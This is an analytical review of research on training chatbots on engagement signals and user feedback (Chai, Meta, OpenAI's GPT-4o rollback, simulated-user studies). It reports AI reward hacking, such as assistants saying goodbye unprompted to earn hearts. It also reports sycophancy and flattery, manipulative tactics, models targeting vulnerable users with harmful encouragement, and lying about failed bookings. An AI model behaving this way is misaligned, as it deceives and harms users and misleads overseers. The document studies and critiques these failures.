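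The researchers then tested such tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the increase came from anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. This supports the mechanism that Pang and colleagues proposed, since angry people did write back. But the participants were trying to leave a companion chatbot, and the researchers chose the tactics, so the result doesn't show that BlenderBot's classifier had learned anything similar.

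To test directly whether provocation increases replies, researchers could randomly send controversial or uncontroversial responses in otherwise similar conversations and count the replies. Reading the replies would matter as much as counting them, because the count would not distinguish a heated discussion that both sides enjoy from a user defending themselves against an insult.

### Chai's tests on live users

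Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used its logs to make these bots more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

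They tried three labels, each matching something the company measured:

- **Continuation.** A response counts as good if the user sends at least K more messages. With K set to 1, this is the same as BlenderBot's "replied".
- **No retry.** The app has a button that makes the bot try again. A response counts as good if the user doesn't press it.
- **Stars.** The app asks for a rating of one to four stars on 5 per cent of responses.

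The researchers trained reward models, mostly based on the small language model GPT-2, to predict these labels. For each message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. Star ratings were less useful than the other labels. About 84 per cent were four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10 per cent.

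The A/B tests, which usually lasted twelve hours, compared the chatbot with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on continuation lengthened conversations by 51 per cent and one trained on retries by 21 per cent, each with 12 million examples. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent, but the company stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. When the researchers deliberately slowed the bot down by a second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter, as would be expected if conversation length measured value.

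In a longer test, the researchers gave new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or none and followed them for thirty days. Retention is the share of those users who used the chatbot on day 30. Changes in retention are relative to the group with no reward model, so if 10 in 100 users returned that day without one, a rise of 30 per cent would mean that 13 in 100 did with one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
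|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues say their work raised conversation length by up to 70 per cent, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30 per cent. Their table doesn't support that link. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, by 12.1 per cent, while the one that barely lengthened them raised it by 24.7 per cent. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so that difference is probably real, but the difference between 24.7 per cent and the third model's 30.3 per cent may not be. The share of responses that users retried changed by about the same amount with all three models, so it can't explain why their retention differed.

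The continuation label may have been worse because it has little to do with the quality of a particular response. Every conversation ends, and with K set to 1 its last response counts as unengaging, even if the user just left for dinner. Chai also limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that number. Under the researchers' definition, the last response before the cut-off counts as unengaging too, although the user may have wanted to go on. A retry, by contrast, applies to one response, and the user who asks for it wants to continue the conversation with a different reply.

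Chai's measure of average conversation length could also fall when a conversation got longer. Half of the conversations on the app ended within ten messages, but about one in a thousand ran to more than 5,000, and these extremes made the average unstable. The researchers therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. If a better response extended a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation would drop out of the calculation, and the average would usually fall.

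The paper is also visibly unfinished. For example, it gives the benefit of raising K from 1 to 2 as "X%". The large effects on length appear in several separate tests, so they probably don't depend on the missing numbers. However, nobody outside the company can rerun the tests on its users.

### What it means when people come back

Retention is better evidence of value than conversation length. People can continue a conversation simply because the next message is already on the screen, but to return weeks later they have to open the app again. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users eventually leave a platform that holds their attention without giving them anything. Chai's results fit that account. The continuation model may have kept people talking in ways that gave them less reason to come back, though the researchers didn't examine the responses to check.

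Use is also better evidence of value for an entertainment app than for most other apps. Someone who keeps returning to a coding assistant may still be trying to fix the same bug, but people use Chai's characters for amusement or company and would have little reason to return if they got neither.

However, people also return to things they would rather give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used a companion chatbot or played word games as a daily task. Of the 65 in each group who answered a follow-up survey, 22 per cent of the chatbot group and 62 per cent of the word-game group had carried on after the study ended. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was not more habit-forming than the games. Chai would have counted the same figures as a success for the word games. The figures alone don't support either reading, because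 they don't show whether people were glad to have carried on.

Chai's limit on free messages also affects retention. A user who runs out in the middle of a story has to pay or come back the next day to continue it. A more gripping bot would make more people hit the limit, and some of them would then count as retained because the app had stopped them the day before.

Retention also does not reliably expose manipulation. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics that kept people talking after a goodbye also made them more likely to say they intended to stop using the app. If people act on those intentions, a company that tracks retention will notice some of the damage. But stated intentions only roughly predict behavior, and a tactic that annoys most users while making a few of them dependent could leave retention unchanged.

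Chai later expressed doubts about retention, though not because it might differ from value to users. The company's 2024 paper *Blending Is All You Need* says that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It therefore adds a measure of engagement, the average time spent per visiting user. This measure shares a weakness with conversation length, because it includes time people spend in the app after they meant to leave.

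### Setting the two studies side by side

Pang and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to Chai's. They say optimising for engagement has negative consequences, which choosing a different signal can reduce. Their results support this for BlenderBot, but they had no live users, so they can't say whether the controversial responses would have driven people away or kept them. Chai tested on tens of thousands of live users but didn't report what the selected responses were like, so its retention gain could have come from better stories, more flattery or more cliffhangers.

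Chai also applied less selection pressure, choosing from four candidates where Pang and colleagues chose from 20. Under the same assumptions as before, four candidates would include a controversial one only about half the time, so Chai's method had less scope to favour any unusual kind of response that scored well.

Whether a response is bad also depends on the app. A user who has chosen to talk to a fictional villain may want unfriendly replies, so counting unfriendly responses on Chai would not settle whether its users were worse off. Asking some users about the selected responses, and then about the app a month later, would have helped show whether the retention figures reflected value to users.

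### Later work on continuation and interaction patterns

Meta used a continuation signal more cautiously in its later social chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that Meta launched publicly on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in July 2024. They trained a separate model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a response. They used its predictions to help rank responses for the chatbot to imitate, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For the reward, they relied mainly on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging response.

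In a small study, the continuation predictor largely agreed with the model of annotators' preferences about which versions were better. This result is more favourable than the one for "replied" in the BlenderBot study. However, the annotators were judging how engaging a response was, so the agreement is little evidence about value to users.

Nie and colleagues found that models trained on users' behaviour were too easy to exploit. The share of favourable signals varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the response. The models also relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. BlenderBot's classifier could have had the same weakness if it learned that arguments tend to continue. Meta's researchers also trained on users' button presses and reactions, and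 its general assistant used these signals more directly in 2025.

Nie and colleagues tested the new versions with week-long A/B tests. Breadth was the average share of days on which users engaged, and depth was the amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch improved both. The exception was version 12, which reduced depth by 2.9 per cent and hardly changed breadth, although the reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually large margin. The researchers concluded that they had pushed the chatbot towards responses the reward model couldn't score reliably, and afterwards aimed to keep that figure below 65 per cent.

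They caught the error by comparing the reward model's predictions with what users did. The same check can't identify responses that increase engagement without benefiting anyone, because engagement is what the company was trying to raise. Meta also monitored its responses for qualities including tone, emoji use and unnecessary refusals, but its published list of measures has none for controversy or provocation.

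Other researchers have moved away from predicting whether a user will continue the conversation. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) of Google DeepMind trained a reward model on how a conversation unfolds instead of its words. They converted each turn into an embedding and measured features such as how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal, how often the assistant repeated itself and how long the pauses were. The model learned to predict users' satisfaction ratings, on a five-point scale, in about 2,100 conversations collected through a crowdsourcing service.

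Given two conversations with different ratings, the model picked the better-rated one 68 per cent of the time. A language model given the whole transcript was right 70 per cent of the time, and the two combined were right 80 per cent of the time. The tests used people whose conversations were not in the training data, so the model hadn't just learned individual users' habits.

In these data, each additional turn was associated with a satisfaction rating about 0.08 points lower, or roughly 0.4 points for five turns. A reward for continuation would have favored the longer, lower-rated conversations. But a hard problem can both lengthen a conversation and lower its rating, so the association doesn't mean that an assistant should keep conversations short. Drifting from the goal also mattered more in troubleshooting than in brainstorming, where a wandering conversation could still satisfy people.

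Gooding and Grefenstette tested this reward only on finished conversations, so no one has yet shown that it improves an assistant. Several of its signals would be easy to game. For example, an assistant penalised for repeating itself could learn to reword the same unhelpful apology. Some signals also depend on the goal that participants wrote down for the study, and ordinary logs don't contain a stated goal.

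Two further projects train on what users say in their replies rather than on whether they reply. Jin and colleagues used people's corrections, comments and earlier conversations to train models towards what each user wanted, and report clear gains over strong baselines. They worked with a fixed set of conversations but argue for doing the same continuously with a deployed model. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that updates a personal assistant while someone uses it, learning from repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. If a user writes "no, I meant last night's game", BlenderBot's "replied" label would count the bot's previous turn as good, whereas these systems can treat the message as evidence that the turn was wrong and as a description of what the user wanted.

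## Meta's assistant trained on Love reactions, 2025

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a response to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to earn more of these hearts. Companies usually train assistants on the preferences of paid annotators, but the researchers argue that annotators following guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. Hearts come from the users themselves. They are also explicit feedback, unlike BlenderBot's "replied" label, which could count an angry reply as approval.

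### Why the researchers chose the heart

The researchers wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking which users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for how many prompts each user had sent on the first day and how often they had asked for images. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

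The researchers chose the heart partly because of this result, but they report no margins of error, so its lead over the thumbs-up could be chance. Also, people who like the assistant on their first day may both give hearts and come back, regardless of what they gave the hearts for.

Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta has enough users to collect plenty of them. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts.

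### Predicting hearts

The reward model estimates

P[Love] = Pr(Love reaction | context, response),

the probability of a heart given the conversation so far and the assistant's response. The context includes up to ten earlier turns. The researchers started from a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3 and trained it to tell the responses with hearts from the rest. Because hearts were a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, the scores are better for comparing responses than as literal probabilities.

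The researchers first tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the training data ended. Given a random response with a heart and a random one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. But hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the model could have been recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the response, which is the shortcut that Nie and colleagues found.

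Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen the better of two responses. They discarded one response from each pair at random and trained a model on the rest. It was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on whole pairs. This is encouraging, but the random choice made every conversation equally likely to supply a good or a bad example. The kind of conversation therefore couldn't predict the label, whereas in Meta's logs it can.

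The second test avoids the problem by having ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong correlation.

The researchers also read the high-scoring responses. Many were warm and emotional, and many were farewells. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

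### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

They therefore combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The assistant, a larger Llama 3 model, wrote four candidate responses to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers used the selected one to update the assistant. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The researchers don't print a formula for the whole objective, but their description amounts roughly to maximising

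0.7H + 0.3S + wL − D,

where H, S and L are the rewards for helpfulness, safety and Love, each on its own prompts, and D is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They compared three versions that differed only in w. They call the weights of 0.1 and 0.3 "10%" and "30%", although the weights add up to more than 1, so the Love reward's actual shares are about 9 and 23 per cent.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
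|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward (w) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from live users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

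Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, and "16 per cent" makes the losses sound larger than they are. Differences in score are easier to interpret because of how the helpfulness model was trained. If one response scores d higher than another, annotators should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of 0.25 therefore means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56 times in 100. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52.

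Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions. The researchers don't report how many prompts they tested, so it's hard to rule out chance. Even so, their summary that hearts rose by up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" describes the version with the largest rise too favourably.

The experiment also can't show whether earning Love reactions conflicts with helpfulness. Raising the weight w rewards the assistant more for earning them, but leaves a smaller share of the training for everything else. The researchers generally found that Love aligned with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. Giving the same weight to a harmless extra reward would have shown how much helpfulness falls just because it gets less of the training.

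### What the live test found

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million responses, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The reported 95 per cent intervals correspond to rises of roughly 1 to 19 per cent for the moderate version and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one.

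These intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, but a user who gives one heart is likely to give others. If the calculation allowed for this, the aggressive version's result would probably still be significant, but the moderate version's result, which was only just significant (p = 0.034), might not be.

The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. A warmer tone may help people who want company, and Han and colleagues' figures don't rule out that some users were better off for it.

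### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. In another example, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day, and this response had a high Love score. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

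The researchers traced the habit to their training data, where responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get a heart. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, much as the students in the ChatGPT histories tended to say thanks at the end.

The word "bye" explains little of the rise in hearts. The share of responses containing it rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, or about two more responses per hundred. If each is twice as likely as an average response to get a heart, the total number of hearts rises by only about 2 per cent. The other 26 points of the increase must come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells that don't use the word.

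Shorter conversations could also raise the figure, because it is a rate per response. Suppose that 1,000 conversations contain five responses each and get five hearts in total, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the assistant ends each conversation after four responses and still gets five hearts, the rate is 0.125 per cent, which is a quarter higher. With the number of hearts unchanged, a 22 per cent fall in responses per conversation would produce the whole 28 per cent rise. Han and colleagues don't report the length of conversations, but both Love-trained versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so it is plausible that their conversations were somewhat shorter.

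Losing those questions isn't necessarily bad. Many were like "How can I help you further?", and Google's animal bot was probably asking too many. But in one of the paper's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline response offers to listen and asks what is on their mind, while the response with the higher Love score leaves out the question and lists places to get help.

Training on hearts produced goodbyes, which is unsurprising. If good answers get 12 hearts in 10,000 and poor ones get 8, a missing heart is almost no evidence about quality, since 9,988 of the good answers and 9,992 of the poor ones don't get one either. The reward model therefore has to learn almost entirely from the few responses that did get hearts, and many of those came at particular moments. For example, when a user has what they wanted and is about to leave, the assistant says goodbye and the user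 may give it a heart. The user's mood and timing lead to both the goodbye and the heart, so a goodbye helps predict hearts in old conversations, but not when the assistant says it to someone who has just arrived.

The reward model could in principle learn the difference, because it takes the earlier turns into account. But earlier assistants presumably rarely said goodbye to a user who had just said hello, so the logs would contain few examples of such a goodbye not getting a heart. Training can then push the assistant towards the responses for which the reward model had the least training data.

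Once an assistant has said goodbye, it may also do so again simply because it reads its own earlier turns. Nie and colleagues found this effect with emojis in Meta's character chatbots. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them, yet the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of the conversation so far.

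### What the researchers did about it

Han and colleagues dealt with the problem mainly by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one. They saw no repeated goodbyes in that version, so they describe it as free of visible reward hacking. But the lower weight made the problem less obvious without removing it, since the share of responses with "bye" had already nearly tripled and the version had lost as many follow-up questions as the aggressive one.

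They suggest that it would be better to reward a response for its Love score only if its helpfulness score is high enough. Suppose a user asks a question. One response answers it and scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.02 for Love, while another is a fond goodbye that scores −1 for helpfulness and 0.10 for Love. If only the Love reward model scores responses to that prompt, the goodbye gets the higher reward. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1 would exclude this goodbye but still allow one to a user who is leaving.

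Han and colleagues adapted their training method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which had already proposed using constraints to detect and reduce reward hacking. That paper criticised the usual practice of tuning weights by human intuition because the results don't carry over to new settings. Han and colleagues used a simple weighted mix and left the constraint to future work.

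For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues also tried predicting Love reactions, but kept only the predictors of continuation and thumbs-up. They did not use either as a direct reward. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The researchers connect this bias with the flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on thumbs ratings. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question before it, so a model trained on those ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions that might have made a good answer possible.

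### Forecasting hearts and measuring value

The correlation of 0.95 is impressive because it holds across whole versions of the assistant, much like the trial-level checks used in medicine. But those checks include the outcome that matters to patients, while here the reward model predicts Love reactions and the live test counts them. The result therefore shows that P[Love] predicts a surrogate metric, and the correlation would be just as strong if Love reactions were unrelated to user value.

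The forecast also held up reasonably well after training. The reward model's average scores rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, while hearts from live users rose by 10 and 28 per cent. The aggressive version's higher scores therefore reflected a real increase in hearts, but it was less helpful by the researchers' own measure.

Han and colleagues say that they "do not claim to directly optimize ground-truth user satisfaction", but they also call Love reactions a solid proxy for it, chiefly because of the link with retention. At the scale of this experiment, that link implies very little extra retention. If the first-day figure is the share of responses with a heart, an increase of 10 percentage points goes with an 8 per cent rise in the odds of staying. The aggressive version raised the share by 0.028 points, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. Even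 if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds by about 0.02 per cent. If half of users stayed before, about 50 more in a million would stay now. The researchers don't report whether retention differed among the three versions, although their randomized test was ideal for measuring this.

They recommend using the reward model to block the release of any version it predicts would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks matter because if a new version corrected more of its users' mistakes and sounded less affectionate, the reward model might correctly predict fewer hearts, and a company that relied on it alone would keep the worse assistant.

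Other researchers have tried predicting several kinds of behaviour at once. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 things a user might do, including expressing appreciation, reporting an insight, complaining and coming back within a few days. The researchers can then give each prediction a positive or negative weight.

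In Zhu and colleagues' simulated conversations, selecting responses only for the user's agreement achieved 95 per cent of the gain in predicted retention from their chosen combination of 26 signals. But selecting for agreement and similar signals made the simulated users write shorter messages and express less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the apparent reduction in distress to users disclosing less, which is close to the opposite of success in a mental-health service. The combination of 26 signals raised appreciation and positive feeling without significantly changing distress.

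Combining signals didn't make the reward safe for every training method. When the researchers maximised the same combination with reinforcement learning, the chatbot's responses grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. A method that required fewer resources, training the chatbot to prefer its own higher-scoring responses, avoided this. In a live A/B test, a chatbot trained this way improved several signs of therapeutic progress as well as retention, which is still a measure of use. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use changes in users' depression symptoms at this scale because the questionnaires are a burden and many people stop filling them in.

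## OpenAI's thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained its assistant on explicit feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's responses. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that same week and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025.

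OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

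### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

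Changes that look harmless separately can add up in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI established that it had added the thumbs reward and that the updated model was sycophantic. It suspected that the reward had helped cause the sycophancy. Neither account reports a direct test, which would be to train the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two.

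*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI attributed the problem to the thumbs reward, but the company named it as one of several possible contributors. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took OpenAI's second account to mean that the company had never before used thumbs ratings as an additional reward. He may be right, but OpenAI's first account says that the company already used such ratings to teach its models. If earlier updates had used the ratings in much the same way without trouble, the weight given to them or the combination of changes would be a more likely cause than the ratings themselves.

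### Why good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations) in areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, mainly for harm that a malicious user could do. Internal experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side responses and patterns of use.

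The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but testers did not explicitly flag it in hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

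The favourable A/B test gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss the testers' doubts, though measurements from the product's users understandably outweighed a vague impression. Users would probably like the new model whether it was a real improvement or mostly flattered them, so a favourable result was likely either way. The thumbs ratings were especially weak evidence because OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ones.

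OpenAI noticed the problem within a weekend of the full release. It was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but it doesn't say which of these revealed the problem. It probably helped that a full release reaches many more people with unusual or serious requests, and that they can describe a bad answer in public as well as rate it.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

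### Training on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't isolate the effect of training a model on users' ratings. A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied that effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. The model talked to the simulated users, who rated it. The researchers then trained it to give more responses like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

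They used four settings in which approval and good advice could diverge.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Bookings with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after the user tried it | Leave out the risks |
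| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people presumably don't want a therapist to encourage their drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage those users and advise the rest properly. It could identify the first group from background information about their character, which might suggest, for instance, that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

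An assistant that encouraged everyone would lose far more approval from the 98 per cent than it gained from the 2 per cent. An assistant that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the minority, gaining their approval without losing any from the majority. If 200 of 10,000 users are in the minority, and encouragement raises the share of them who give a thumbs-up from 20 to 90 per cent, the assistant gains 140 thumbs-up, or 1.4 for every hundred users. An A/B test would show this as a modest improvement.

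Williams and colleagues found that the obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

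The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

No real users took part, and the researchers designed some simulated users to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience, but they say their argument requires only a small minority of real people to give such ratings. That is plausible, but real users leave most responses unrated and may reveal less about themselves, which would make it harder for a model to learn about that minority. The models are also small and old by today's standards. More capable models might be better at resisting the pressure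 to cause harm, or better at identifying which users will reward which behavior.

Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 because it was widespread. If an update misbehaved only with the few people who approved of the behaviour, most users would never see anything to complain about.

### When preference training amplifies agreement

Companies also train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs.

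Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the responses the model might give before this training into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Light training makes agreement more common if the agreeing responses have a higher average reward:

E[r | agrees] − E[r | corrects] > 0

Here r is the learned reward and E is the average over responses, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. If the model was already almost certain to correct the user, training has few agreeing responses to reinforce, so the effect is small. With heavier training, the highest rewards matter more than the average, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even where corrections score better on average.

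A reward model can give corrections a higher average score than agreement even if raters usually prefer agreement, because it also learns how strong their preferences are. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten equally likely corrections. The agreeing response beats nine of them 60 per cent of the time, but beats the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, only 1 per cent of the time. It wins about 54 per cent of the votes overall. A standard reward model fitted to these votes still gives the corrections a slightly higher average score, because it scores the clear one so far above the rest.

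Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. They used factual questions to which they added a user's wrong suggestion, or exchanges in which the user objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several responses to each of these prompts and selected the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common as the number of responses grew. On the remaining prompts, where the corrections had the higher average reward, the same selection made agreement less common.

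Thumbs ratings may be worse than paid raters' choices in this respect, because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A user with a mistaken belief ends up rating the correction, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that having users rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

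A study from Meta offers some indirect evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the responses were in three public collections of human preferences, and distinguished claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

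| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the requests | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People's general preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like being agreed with. However, Chatbot Arena's users clearly preferred answers that agreed with invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, but it doesn't test it, because the collections also differ in their instructions and the kinds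 of claims people made.

The same study provides evidence about memory, another possible cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a synthetic profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A company could therefore fix its thumbs reward and still have a model that agrees too much when given information about the user.

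### How people rated conversations that could harm them

Users may not notice sycophancy. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. One went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the first, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse, yet they rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Seventy-one per cent said they noticed no difference. With so few students, the researchers could have missed some difference in the ratings. Ratings like these wouldn't have favoured the sycophantic chatbot or revealed that students did worse with it.

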